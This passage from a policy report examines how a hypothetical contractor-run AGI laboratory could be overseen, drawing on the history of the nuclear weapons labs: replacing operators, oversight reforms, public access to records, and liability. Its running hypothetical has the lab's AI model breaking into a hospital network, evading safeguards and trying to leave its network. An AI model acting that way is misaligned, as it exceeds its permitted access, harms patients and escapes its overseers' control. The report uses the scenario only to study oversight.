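A threat can influence behavior even if the agency rarely carries it out. Other operators will have noticed that Los Alamos National Security lost eight possible years of fees, which could have been worth up to $500 million at the 2014 rate. Parent organizations that return as part of a new team also lose something, because they have to share the fee and control with new partners. The University of California, for example, is still involved with Los Alamos but no longer chooses the laboratory's director alone.

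Existing operators also lose fairly often. Teams without any member of the existing operator won seven of the 12 large competitions where the comparison was possible. This figure includes cleanup and support contracts, which attract more bidders, so it probably overstates the risk for a national laboratory's operator. Still, the results show that officials are willing to choose a newcomer when one bids.

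Defenders of recompetition can argue that a new operator should keep the existing workforce, because technicians know the hazards of a plutonium building and dismissing them would be dangerous. They can add that replacing senior managers may be enough if those managers' priorities caused the failure. This argument is persuasive when managers ignored warnings or set unrealistic deadlines, but less so when the failure came from weak federal oversight, which a new operator inherits.

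The threat of losing the contract also seems to have little connection with annual ratings. NNSA decided in 2020 to replace CNS, yet it rated the company's work at Y-12 Excellent in 2024 and 2025. Perhaps CNS improved because its contract was at risk. But if an operator can earn an Excellent rating and still lose its contract, or keep the contract because a competition collapsed, it may conclude that renewal depends mostly on things it can't control.

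### Replacing the operator of an AGI laboratory

Suppose the invented AGI laboratory's model breaks into the hospital network 18 months into the 60-month contract, and the department decides at once to replace the operator. If the replacement took as long as it did at Brookhaven, the fastest case in the table, a new company would take over ten months later. In those ten months, the old operator would spend about $8.3 billion of the government's money and might train one or more new models. If the replacement took as long as it did at Jefferson Laboratory, the new operator would take over 46 months into the contract.

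The department could move faster by using the legal exception for urgent needs to choose a new operator without competitive bidding, but the transition would still take time. Transitions took two months at Jefferson Laboratory and about four at the much larger Los Alamos. The new operator would probably be a competitor of the old one, so it would gain access to a rival's work, and the old operator would probably fight the decision.

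Replacing the operator is therefore too slow to control a dangerous model. The department would instead have to order the existing operator to stop a training run or disconnect the model, and be prepared to leave expensive chips idle. Termination would be a later and fairly small penalty. Ending the contract after two years would cost the operator at most $300 million in fees for the remaining three years. Losing access to the government's chips might hurt a large AI company more.

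The department would keep the weights, so a competent new team could run the model, test it and train it further. But the team couldn't tell from the weights why the developers chose a particular mixture of data, which training runs failed, or what the developers did when the model started to behave strangely. To build the next model, or find the cause of a fault in this one, the new operator would want the training data, code, test results and logs, and would need people who could interpret them.

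An AI project's weights, training pipelines and test suites can have different owners. Under Fermilab's clause on AI research, a separate agreement allocates rights in all three, and a partner can protect trade secrets it developed with its own money. The government may let its laboratories use this protected data within limits, but only if the partner has delivered it. An AI company would probably bring its most valuable training methods with it and would have strong reason to keep them out of the delivered files.

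Staff would be the hardest part to replace. Most employees at Los Alamos stayed in 2006 and 2018, but at an AGI laboratory the operator's parent could offer its best researchers their old jobs back on the day the contract ended. Suppose 1,900 of 2,000 employees joined the new operator, but the 100 who left included most of the people who planned the large training runs. The department could report that 95% of the workforce had stayed, even though the laboratory might be unable to train another model for months.

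A university-led consortium would be easier to replace in this respect because its staff would have no commercial laboratory to return to. If the operator were an AI company, the department could test how much it depended on the company in advance by asking an independent team to retrain a small version of the model using only the government's files. If the team had to keep asking the operator for help, the department would know it was still too dependent on the company to end the contract.

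## Attempts to reform the governance of the nuclear weapons laboratories

Replacing a laboratory's operator doesn't change the federal officials who supervise the laboratory. Since the 1990s, Congress and the Department of Energy have tried to improve that supervision by giving the weapons laboratories an agency of their own, cutting back rules and inspections, and asking outsiders for advice. The same complaints have recurred, and some of the reforms have conflicted with each other.

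### A separate agency

President Clinton signed the law creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on October 5, 1999, a few months after the Rudman panel proposed a more independent agency. According to the *NNSA Implementation Plan* by the Special Panel on Department of Energy Reorganization, Congress acted because of a major espionage scandal, decades of mismanagement and confused lines of authority. Congress kept the weapons program inside the Department of Energy but made NNSA "semi-autonomous".

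In law, NNSA's semi-autonomy mostly concerns who may give orders to whom. The Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Act* (2024), an updated text of the law, places the NNSA Administrator under the Secretary of Energy, who may delegate this authority only to the Deputy Secretary. Except in intelligence matters, no other official from outside NNSA may direct its staff or its contractors' employees. In 2000 Congress also barred most officials from holding posts in both NNSA and the rest of the department at the same time.

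If a Department of Energy safety office outside NNSA learned that Los Alamos was storing plutonium badly, it couldn't order the laboratory or NNSA's field office to fix the problem. The Secretary could ask the safety office to review the matter and recommend a solution, but only the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or someone in NNSA could give the order.

The laboratories have a single chain of command but more than one source of rules. The Secretary of Energy sets policy for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the NNSA Administrator may add policies unless the Secretary objects, and NNSA's security chief has to carry out both sets of policies. NNSA also has its own lawyers, personnel staff and congressional liaison, which duplicate offices the Department of Energy already had.

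In 2014 a panel created by Congress concluded that this "experiment" had failed. Its co-chairs were Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces. *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (Augustine and Mies, 2014) described duplicated work, confused authority and weak accountability. Too many people could stop essential work, and those responsible for finishing it often had their decisions ignored or overturned. The Pentagon no longer trusted NNSA to deliver weapons and buildings on time and within budget.

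NNSA Administrator Frank Klotz said he "categorically rejects" the idea that NNSA was a failed experiment. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 31* reports that he pointed to progress in nonproliferation and in maintaining warheads without nuclear tests. The panel had praised NNSA's work in both areas, so the disagreement was more about how well the agency was run than about its technical record.

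The panel's findings also suggest that semi-autonomy was not the only cause of the problems. The panel considered them more cultural than organizational, and traced most of them to national leaders' loss of interest in nuclear weapons after the Cold War. It also found that Naval Reactors, which develops reactors for warships, performed at a world-class level. Naval Reactors is part of NNSA, but a 1982 executive order defines its responsibilities, and its head has direct access to the Secretary. Its success suggests that an office inside a semi-autonomous agency can work well if its authority is clear.

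The panel eventually recommended undoing the separation by replacing NNSA with an Office of Nuclear Security inside the department, one of 19 major recommendations that Mies (2016) summarized in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*. Augustine called making NNSA fully independent a "very inferior second-best option", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 9*. Congress has done neither, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) still describes NNSA as semi-autonomous.

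The Rudman and Augustine-Mies panels both complained of confused authority, but the Rudman panel wanted the nuclear weapons program to be more separate from the Department of Energy, while the Augustine-Mies panel wanted it to be less separate. Changing how independent an agency is from its department evidently doesn't settle who is in charge.

Congress has also tried to make NNSA better informed. A 2013 law gave it a federal director of cost estimating and allowed only government officials to review estimates for projects costing more than $500 million. But the director may use the operators' data, so this check depends partly on the organizations it is meant to oversee.

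### Fewer rules and inspections

In 1995 a task force led by Robert Galvin of Motorola studied ten of the Department of Energy's laboratories. It argued that the government supervised them far too closely and was now, in effect, running them itself. The department's orders imposed about 30,000 requirements on some of the larger laboratories, and many laboratories sent their budget documents to more than 100 offices. After one contractor employee had a car accident, the department required everyone who drove on laboratory business to take a defensive driving course.

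Galvin's task force proposed transferring the laboratories to one or more nonprofit corporations, with trustees appointed by the president. The Department of Energy would become a customer, paying for results without telling the laboratories how to produce them. The task force left open whether to include the weapons laboratories.

The comparison with an ordinary customer isn't very convincing. A company that buys steel can test its strength and buy from another mill, but the department often can't judge a weapon design without help from the laboratories. The task force also relied heavily on people with an interest in less supervision. Its estimate that the plan would make the laboratories 20% to 50% more effective was based largely on the guesses of people who worked there.

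The department promised to simplify its orders and reduce the burden of audits, but it objected to the task force's ideas about managing the laboratories, according to the physics organization AIP.

Contractor assurance systems later offered a less drastic way to reduce inspections, by letting federal staff concentrate on dangerous activities. Some field offices cut their staff by half. NNSA adopted this approach before the Y-12 break-in but worried that its laboratories' systems weren't mature enough to replace federal inspections.

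In 2014 Congress ordered another review, by the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories. The commission visited all 17 laboratories, and the Department of Energy published its report in October 2015. The report blamed both the laboratories and the department for their loss of trust in each other. Laboratories hid some of their contacts with Congress, reported problems late and quietly started new programs. The department responded with more milestones, budget limits and instructions about how to do the work.

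The commission also found that the department tended to punish every laboratory for the failures of a few. Requests had to pass through several layers of officials, nearly all of whom could refuse them, while only the most senior could approve them. Each layer added a margin of safety, so the final decision could be much more cautious than any one official had intended.

Budgets had become similarly fragmented. For fiscal year 2014, Congress divided nuclear weapons funding into 70 parts. The department divided these into 321 budget codes, and then into 1,278 separate amounts when it assigned the money to particular sites. Moving more than $5 million or 10% of a major budget line, whichever was lower, required congressional approval, which took three to six months. A laboratory that finished one project under budget might therefore be unable to spend the savings on another that was running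 late.

But the Office of Science's budget was almost as fragmented, with 1,054 separate amounts, and the commission thought some of that office's laboratories had much better relationships with their federal overseers. The Office of Science divides its money among more laboratories, so the burden on each may be lighter. Even so, fragmented budgets probably don't explain most of the distrust at NNSA.

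The commission proposed that each laboratory agree on a short annual plan with the department, and that laboratories that earned the department's trust get more freedom. It suggested that ordinary federal, state and industry standards could replace the department's rules for unclassified work that involved neither nuclear material nor other serious hazards. It also wanted to replace award fees with fixed fees, as NASA had done at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory about six years earlier. Staff there said the change had reduced bureaucracy.

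*DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs* (Ambrose, 2016) reports that the Department of Energy and two of its advisory bodies largely agreed with the commission's findings. In *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight disagreed, rejecting the idea that excessive oversight was the main problem and doubting that the recommendations would help the most troubled laboratories.

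The watchdog group's criticism of the evidence was reasonable. The commission counted external assessments from lists the laboratories supplied, and found that the problem of burdensome and duplicative assessments was worst at the NNSA laboratories. However, these laboratories also handle much of the most dangerous material. Livermore's field office made more than 1,000 brief inspection visits a year, or about four each working day, which may not be excessive for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and the count doesn't show how many accidents the visits prevented.

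The commission also compared the contractor-run laboratories with the government-run National Energy Technology Laboratory. It thought the government-run laboratory's research was less consistently good, and suggested that the department consider hiring a contractor to run the research side. This is weak evidence for contractor operation, because the laboratory also managed contracts for the department. As a result, only about 10% of its money went to its own research, and the commission thought managing contracts distracted its director.

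### Advice from outside the department

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an independent federal body that advises the Secretary of Energy on safety at nuclear weapons sites. Congress created it in 1988. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them. The board can investigate a site and make formal recommendations, but it can't fine an operator or close a building. The Secretary must answer the recommendations publicly but may reject them.

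Galvin's task force believed the board already had too much influence and gave too little thought to the cost of its recommendations. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to documents and to some less hazardous facilities. Congress responded the next year by strengthening the board's legal right to information. The board depends on this access because it cannot give orders and can influence the department only by finding problems and making them public.

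The department can also accept advice without acting on it, as it apparently did with the 2022 request for clearer standards for overseeing operators. A president who dislikes outside review can weaken the board by leaving seats empty.

In 2016, Congress also ordered a joint panel of the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration to track changes at NNSA and check whether earlier reforms had taken hold. In March 2018, the panel urged NNSA's new Administrator to lead work on a ten-year plan for the laboratories and plants, according to ExchangeMonitor. The National Academies' *Report 3 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2019) revisited the five problems that the Augustine-Mies panel had identified in 2014, including overlap between the department and NNSA.

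The panel's final report in 2020 found that NNSA had taken steps to address these concerns, but still made 16 proposals. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 41*, the report referred back to the 2014 panel's recommendation of a fixed term for the Administrator. The Rudman panel had described officials waiting out reforms, which a fixed term might make harder.

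In September 2022, NNSA published its own review, the Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative, which involved conversations with former NNSA and laboratory leaders, among others. Tilden (2023), one of the initiative's leaders, listed recommendations to end award fees and give every operator a five-year contract, with at least one five-year extension available for good performance. These changes would reduce yearly arguments between NNSA and the operators over ratings, but they would also remove one of the agency's few financial penalties.

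GAO reviewed the initiative and considered six of its reforms to be at high risk of fraud, waste, abuse or mismanagement. NNSA would need to carry these out carefully, though they wouldn't necessarily fail. NNSA was still using award fees in its evaluations for fiscal year 2025, three years after the initiative recommended dropping them.

### Loosening since 2025

In February 2025 the department abruptly dismissed NNSA employees, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. The department said it had dismissed fewer than 50 people, while other estimates ran to more than 300. The department still lost thousands of staff that year, and it loosened its rules for construction projects.

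Like the reforms before the Y-12 break-in, these changes reduce supervision, but they are harder to undo. A later official could reverse the earlier reforms with a memo, while experienced inspectors are much harder to replace. If another serious accident led Congress to demand closer supervision, the department might not have the people to provide it.

### Whether there is a cycle

People who work on the laboratories often describe a cycle in which a failure leads to stricter controls, the laboratories complain that they can't get their work done, officials relax the controls, and another failure follows. The main changes since 1995 fit this pattern fairly well.

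| Period | What prompted the change | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Galvin's complaints about rules and audits | Promised simpler orders and fewer audits |
| 1999 | Espionage scandal | Created NNSA and tightened security |
| 2009–2010 | Complaints about excessive oversight | Relied more on operators' own reports |
| 2012–2013 | Y-12 break-in | Removed managers and disowned the hands-off approach |
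| 2014–2016 | Panels' findings of lost trust | Largely agreed with the 2015 commission's findings |
| 2025 | A new administration's priorities | Lost staff and loosened construction rules |

The best evidence for a cycle comes from 2009 to 2013, when officials relaxed their supervision, left known faults unrepaired at Y-12, and changed their approach after the break-in. The 2015 commission also observed that Congress had tightened its control of budgets and ordered more studies after several widely publicized failures.

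However, most of the table describes what officials promised or announced. Establishing a cycle would require yearly figures for inspections, requirements and federal staff at each site, showing that they rose after failures and fell after complaints. The panels provide only scattered numbers. Galvin's count of 30,000 requirements and the commission's count of assessments, for example, measure different things and were made nearly 20 years apart.

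Complaints about too much control and too little have not alternated neatly. Panels objected to excessive control in 1995, 2014 and 2015, and some of these objections came soon after the break-in at Y-12, which had followed a period of unusually light supervision. Control can also be too tight and too loose at the same time. At Los Alamos in 2006, for example, a scientist could reasonably have complained about paperwork while the USB ports on classified computers stayed open.

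The panels weren't fully independent of one another. Augustine co-chaired the 2014 panel and sat on the 2015 commission. T. J. Glauthier, who co-chaired the commission, had served on the 2014 panel. The commission also cited the 2014 panel and Galvin's task force in support of its diagnosis. It wrote that more than 50 earlier reports showed a "strikingly consistent pattern of criticism", but part of that consistency may have come from the same people reading and repeating one another's work.

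However, *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, criticized earlier studies for producing "a mountain of incompatible recommendations". This criticism and the claim that the studies agreed could both be accurate, since panels often agreed that authority was confused but disagreed about who should have it.

Some laboratories also improved steadily. The commission reported that Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest had much stronger relationships with their federal overseers in 2015 than ten years earlier, which suggests that no cycle affected the whole system.

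There is evidence of at least one swing in oversight, at NNSA around the time of the Y-12 break-in, but not of a regular cycle across the department. The more persistent problem seems to be that officials respond to failures by adding rules for everyone and to complaints by cutting supervision in general, neither of which ensures that someone competent is watching the most dangerous work.

The same thing could easily happen at the invented AGI laboratory after the hospital break-in. Suppose the department requires a federal official to approve every change to the operator's internal AI tools. The operator makes 2,000 changes a year, and a proper review takes three days, so the department needs about 27 full-time reviewers. If it has six, they can review 440 changes, and the other 1,560 must wait or go through unread. After a year of complaints, the department might drop the rule. But if only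 100 of the changes give a model internet access or similar new powers, two reviewers could review them all.

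## Public access to records held by operators

The operator of a contractor-run laboratory writes and keeps most of the documents that outsiders need to check on the laboratory. The public's right to read a document depends mainly on who owns it and whether the agency has a copy. Federal officials can see much more, including records that belong to the operator.

### When a document is an agency record

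The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, such as those for classified information, trade secrets and personal privacy. A private operator normally isn't an agency, so a request about its work must go to the department. The department must search for a document only if it counts as an "agency record", a term that Congress left undefined when it passed the act.

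The Supreme Court's *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) concerned a long study of diabetes treatments. Private doctors and scientists at 12 clinics ran it with about $15 million in federal grants and produced more than 55 million records. They reported that one drug increased the risk of death from heart disease, and the Food and Drug Administration relied on the study when it proposed new warning labels. A group of doctors who doubted the findings asked the researchers for the raw data, then asked the government after the researchers refused.

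The Court ruled 7–2 that the government didn't have to provide the data. The health department had paid for the study and had the right to inspect the data or take permanent custody of them, but it had never taken custody. The Court held that an agency must have created or obtained a record before it can be required to release it, and that a right to obtain the record isn't enough. Regulators had copied a small sample of the data for an audit, and the critics got that sample.

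In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), a publisher wanted copies of court decisions that the Justice Department had received in tax cases. The Court ruled for the publisher and held that the agency must have created or obtained the document and must control it when the request arrives. An agency controls a document that it acquired in the legitimate course of its work. This definition would exclude private letters that an official keeps in an office drawer.

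In 2007 Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act to cover records that a contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". This clearly covers a company that stores an agency's old files in a warehouse. An operator that writes training logs while developing a model could argue that it is doing research, not managing records, so the amendment doesn't apply.

FOIA Wiki's *Major Supreme Court FOIA Cases* summarizes *Forsham* as placing contractors' records, like those of grant recipients, outside FOIA. That summary is too broad for a GOCO laboratory, because the government owns most of what its operator produces, whereas the diabetes researchers in *Forsham* owned their data.

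### The ownership clause

The standard clause for management and operating contracts is in the Department of Energy's *Access to and ownership of records* (2024). It makes every record that the operator acquires or generates under the contract government property, apart from five categories that belong to the operator:

- employment and medical files, including records of employees' concerns and of confidential internal investigations;
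- confidential financial information, corporate governance records, and correspondence with parts of the company away from the site, such as its headquarters;
- most records of the operator's own purchasing;
- legal opinions, litigation files and privileged documents;
- some technology-transfer records, such as license agreements, patent applications and protected results of joint research with companies.

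The Department of Energy's (2022) FOIA rule is more generous than *Forsham*. It lets the public obtain government-owned records even if only the operator has them, unless a FOIA exemption applies. The department also promises to apply the rule in a way that maximizes disclosure about the environment, public health or safety, and employee grievances.

The rule excludes technical data if the operator certifies that disclosure would cause it competitive harm. It also excludes information the operator claims is privileged. The public can get these records only if the government has a copy, and even then the usual exemptions apply.

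Suppose the operator of an AGI laboratory certifies that its test results have commercial value. If a field office official reads the results on the operator's screen without taking a copy, FOIA probably doesn't cover them. If the official emails them to headquarters, the department may have to defend withholding them. This gives officials a reason not to take copies, even though they may need them to do their jobs.

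The department's access is much wider. It may inspect, copy and audit all records the operator holds under the contract, including those the operator owns, at any reasonable time. When the contract ends, it can demand the operator-owned records or copies of them, and it then owns whatever it receives. Under a companion rule, the Department of Energy's *Access to and ownership of records*, contracting officers "may agree" to let the operator own these categories of records if the government keeps its inspection rights. So the department could presumably keep ownership of some of them at an AGI laboratory.

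If an AI company operated the laboratory, executives at the parent company might make important safety decisions in their correspondence with the laboratory, which would belong to the operator. The department could read the copies held at the laboratory. But its right of inspection covers records in the operator's possession, so it might not cover a memo that circulated only among the parent's executives.

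The operator must pass the clause on only to subcontractors whose work involves hazards such as radiation, asbestos, beryllium or toxic chemicals. A company that labels training data or tests models would not be covered, so the department would need to write a broader requirement into the contract.

While revising its purchasing rules, the Department of Energy accidentally deleted four of the clause's five categories of operator-owned records, leaving only the category for employment and medical files. The error took effect in December 2024. The department corrected it nearly seven months later, explaining that the shorter text left it unclear whether records in the missing categories were federal records (Department of Energy, 2025).

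### Confidential business information

An agency record may still be exempt from release. For an AI company, the most useful exemption would probably be the one for confidential commercial information, which the Supreme Court made easier to claim in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received from food stamp purchases. For decades, many courts had required proof that releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement 6–3. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

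Suppose an operator gives the department an evaluation showing that a model can bypass security controls. Before 2019, to withhold it from the public, the operator might have had to show that competitors would benefit from seeing it. Now the operator may only need to show that it never publishes such evaluations and that the department promised to keep this one private.

The operator's claim would face at least two difficulties. First, a 2016 amendment to FOIA generally allows an agency to withhold a record only if it can foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. The Department of Energy's *DOE Chief FOIA Officer Report 2026* (2026) cites Justice Department guidelines under which agencies should confirm in their replies that they have considered foreseeable harm. Second, the Court's test refers to information that its *owner* keeps private. If the government owns the evaluation,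 a court might be less willing to let the operator decide that it is confidential.

### Data and models in the Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy's terms for AI research are less favorable to public access than its standard clause for operators. These terms appear in clause H.46 of Fermilab's contract, *Contractor's Obligations Regarding Funding Opportunity Announcement DE-FOA-0003612 Genesis Mission* (2026), and in the department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026).

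Both sets of terms offer an open version and a proprietary one. Under the open version, the government gets "unlimited rights" in all the data it receives, so it can publish them or let others use them for any purpose. Under the proprietary version, the partner can restrict disclosure of "curated data", produced while the team cleans and prepares scientific data for AI, and "model data", produced while it creates the model. Model data would presumably include the weights.

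Fermilab's clause allows this protection for up to five years after the data were created, unless the department authorizes a different period. The sample agreements leave the number of years blank. The government gets unlimited rights when the period ends, and it can remove the restriction earlier if the data become public or the partner breaks the rules on foreign access. Five years is a long time in AI; ChatGPT was not yet five years old when the department published these terms in July 2026.

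Both documents leave ownership of a trained model, its prompts and its outputs to a separate agreement between the laboratory and its partner. The partner does not have to ask the department before claiming copyright in data it produces. The sample terms also let the partner remove business-sensitive passages from the copy of the agreement it sends to the department, as long as the department can still confirm that the agreement meets its requirements.

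The sample terms for curated data and models exclude some information from protection, including a summary report and general test results that demonstrate "technical breakthroughs, milestones or achievements". They have no exclusion for tests that reveal a danger. A partner could therefore restrict a test in which a model evaded its safeguards, even if it had to let the department publish the same model's success at designing materials.

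An other transaction is a federal agreement that is not a procurement contract and is exempt from most procurement rules. The sample agreement states that it is also not a grant, cooperative agreement or loan, and that only its own terms and the laws on other transactions apply. It contains no general clause making the company's records government property. The public would therefore be in much the same position as the doctors in *Forsham*, able to request records the department had obtained but not those the company had kept.

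Government officials still have strong formal rights of access. The company must provide any information, documents or site access that the department, its inspector general or GAO requests for work under the agreement. For audits, these officials have "unrestricted access" to relevant records, though they must give written notice, come during business hours and follow the company's security requirements.

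The company has to keep most research records for only three years after its final report. Suppose it produces a dataset six months into a one-year project and submits its final report three months after the project ends. The company could discard its logs four and a quarter years after the project began, but the dataset could remain protected for another 15 months. By the time outsiders could examine the dataset, the company might have discarded the records needed to check it.

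### The invented laboratory's records

Suppose the hypothetical AGI laboratory has a standard management and operating contract with no special terms for AI. After its model breaks into the hospital group's network, investigators and journalists ask for six kinds of records. The table shows the likely result of each request.

| Record | Likely owner | Department, inspector general and GAO | Congress and courts | Public |
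|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Government | Can inspect and copy them | Can demand them; a court may limit who sees them | Probably not, if the operator certifies their commercial value |
| Evaluation results | Government | Can inspect and copy them | Can demand them; a court may limit who sees them | Perhaps a redacted version |
| Internal messages | Government, but the operator for messages to headquarters | Can inspect the operator's copies of both | Can demand both, though a court may protect legal advice | Some messages within the laboratory, but few to headquarters |
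| Incident reports | Government | Department probably has them already; the others can inspect them | Can demand them | Probably, with redactions |
| Weights | Government | Can examine them under security controls | Could have experts examine them on site | Almost certainly not |
| Transcripts of AI agents | Government | Can inspect them, but can't read them all | Can demand selected transcripts | Perhaps a few redacted extracts |

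The department, its inspector general and GAO could rely on the contract's inspection clause. The inspector general and congressional committees can also subpoena evidence. A court would normally become involved only if someone sued or prosecutors brought a case. The hospitals could then ask for the records showing who had approved internet access, including the operator's messages to headquarters.

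It is slightly uncertain whether model weights are records under FOIA. Early Department of Justice guidance cites one case in which a court treated a film about tuna fishing as a record, and another in which a court held that the rifle from the Kennedy assassination was not one because it contained no information in language or other symbols. Weights are numbers in a file, so they seem closer to the film, although nobody can read them like a document. The question may matter little in practice, because the government would almost certainly have grounds to withhold the weights, and a journalist would learn more from the evaluation results.

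AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, and their transcripts record the instructions they received, what they wrote while working and the actions they took. These transcripts could be the best evidence of how the break-in happened, but their volume would be a problem. If 10,000 agents each produced a million words a day, the laboratory would need more than 83,000 people, each reading 120,000 words a day, to read all ten billion words.

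Under the department's rules, a FOIA request must describe the records well enough for staff to find them with reasonable effort. A request for "every transcript in which a model tried to leave its network" is clear, but staff could answer it only if someone had already labeled those transcripts or if software could find them. If the operator used its own model to search, the department would again be relying on the operator to report its own failures.

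The operator might also have deleted the transcripts. The ownership clause requires operators to keep all records, whoever owns them, according to schedules approved by the National Archives. But if no schedule mentions agent transcripts, the operator might treat them as temporary computer files and delete them after a few weeks.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can sometimes disclose information that a request for documents would miss. A federal law protects contractors' employees from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe is gross mismanagement, gross waste, a violation of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. To be protected, they must report it to a recipient named in the law, such as a member of Congress, an inspector general, GAO, an official overseeing the contract, or a company manager responsible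 for investigating misconduct. The Department of Energy has an additional program for its own contractors' employees.

The federal law doesn't protect an employee who goes only to a journalist. It also exempts work for intelligence agencies, which have separate rules. AI researchers could find it difficult to show a "specific" danger, as the law requires. An employee who saw managers rate two attempted break-ins as minor would have a fairly strong case, but one who suspected that a future model might deceive its operators would have a weaker one.

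The operator also owns the records of concerns that employees raise inside the company. The department could still inspect these records, but it would have to know to ask for them.

The department's additional program may not last. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (May 2026) proposed that many of its regulations, including the one that created the program, expire one year after a final rule takes effect unless the department extends them. It proposed five years for some others, such as those on worker safety and access to classified information. The one-year list also includes the procedures for fining contractors over breaches of classified information, the kind of penalty the University of California faced in 2007.

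The law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department had also issued a faster version of the rule, due to take effect on July 13, but withdrew it after objections. The slower proposal was still pending. The department promises to invite comments before letting a regulation expire, but one objector pointed out that regulations could lapse even if it never asked for any. The separate federal law would still protect employees if the program ended.

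Genesis Mission companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to authorized investigators. The sample terms also require these agreements to preserve employees' existing rights to communicate with Congress and report dangers to an inspector general. However, the federal law against retaliation protects employees of contractors and grant recipients, and an other transaction is neither a procurement contract nor a grant. An employee who suffered retaliation might therefore have to argue that the law applies before arguing the facts of the case.

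Even with a clear legal right, an AI researcher may decide not to speak up. Winning back a job can take months or years, and the few companies that could offer similar work may be reluctant to hire someone who has reported an employer.

### Keeping records secret from the public but not from officials

Some of these records should not be public. Anyone with enough computers could use published weights, and the transcript of the attack on the hospital group might help someone repeat it. Publication could also make incident reports less candid. Staff at the Los Alamos cleanup site were reluctant to record problems even in an internal system, and they would probably be more reluctant if journalists could read every entry.

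These are good reasons to limit publication, but much weaker reasons to keep the records from officials. An inspector with a security clearance can read the attack transcript at the laboratory without taking a copy. A congressional committee can learn, without receiving the code the model used, that the operator rated earlier break-in attempts as minor. The ownership clause already lets the department inspect operator-owned records that the public can't obtain.

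Officials' access to records helps only if they use what they find. In 2006, NNSA's site office received emails about the open USB ports at Los Alamos, but the ports stayed open. Officials may also have reasons to keep quiet about a warning they ignored. Official access can't fully replace public records, because public records let outsiders notice such failures.

Secrecy can also make sound findings harder to believe. According to the Supreme Court, a Food and Drug Administration judge in a later dispute over one of the diabetes drugs concluded that the unavailability of the underlying data cast "considerable doubt" on the study's reliability. People would have similar grounds to doubt a claim that an AGI system is safe if no outsider could examine the tests behind it.

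Releasing part of a record can often reduce the conflict. FOIA requires agencies to release the parts of a document that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. After the hospital break-in, the department could publish the date, the harm to patients, the ratings given to earlier attempts and which office approved internet access, while withholding the details of the attack. But if the operator wrote the public account, someone in the government would still need to compare it with the transcripts.

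## Indemnity and liability for operators

The operator of a government-owned laboratory doesn't always pay for the harm it causes. If a nuclear accident at a Department of Energy site injures the public, the government pays the victims' claims under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, even if the operator was grossly negligent. No similar law exists for AI. People harmed by an AGI laboratory's model could probably sue the operator, but they might struggle to collect damages.

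### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage private companies to do nuclear work and to protect anyone an accident might injure. For Department of Energy contractors, the act relies on an indemnity, a promise by the government to pay claims against them. The department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains how the indemnity works.

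1. The department must indemnify any contractor whose work could cause a nuclear incident. The coverage applies even if someone forgets to put the clause in the contract.
2. After an incident, victims sue in the local federal court, which mostly applies the state's ordinary law on negligence and similar wrongs.
3. In the most serious incidents, defendants may lose the right to argue that they were not at fault. Victims then need to show only that the incident harmed them.
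4. The government pays the resulting awards or settlements, plus legal costs it has approved. It can promise this money before Congress appropriates it.

The act protects subcontractors, suppliers and anyone else who might be legally liable, including companies with no connection to the department. In a 1957 Senate report's example, the government would pay the claims against an airline whose badly maintained plane crashed into a reactor.

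The indemnity covers gross negligence and willful misconduct, so victims keep their compensation even if the contractor behaved especially badly. It excludes workers' compensation claims, acts of war, and damage to on-site property that the contractor was using for the work. The department reads these exclusions narrowly and would pay for damage caused by sabotage or terrorism.

The current cap is about $16.6 billion per incident in the United States. The Department of Energy's *Adjustment of Indemnification Amount for Inflation* (2023) raised it from $13.7 billion after consumer prices rose by 21% in five years. The cap also limits the total that all responsible parties can owe, so victims can't collect damages above it from the operator.

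If a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the president has 90 days to send Congress a plan for paying them in full. The government can't pay out more than 15% of the cap, or about $2.5 billion, without the court's approval, so that early claimants don't use up the money. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* commits Congress to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public. But the Congress in office at the time would have to decide what was necessary and vote for the money.

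The department's authority to sign these agreements was due to expire at the end of 2025, but a 2024 law extended it to December 31, 2065. The same law raised the limit for incidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion, as the American Nuclear Society notes.

Commercial reactors have a similar cap, but their owners fund the coverage. After a serious accident, they would owe up to $165.9 million for each reactor, for a total of about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. The department's contractors don't belong to such a pool. Under the act, the Secretary of Energy may, but need not, require them to carry insurance for part of the risk.

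### Penalties for safety violations

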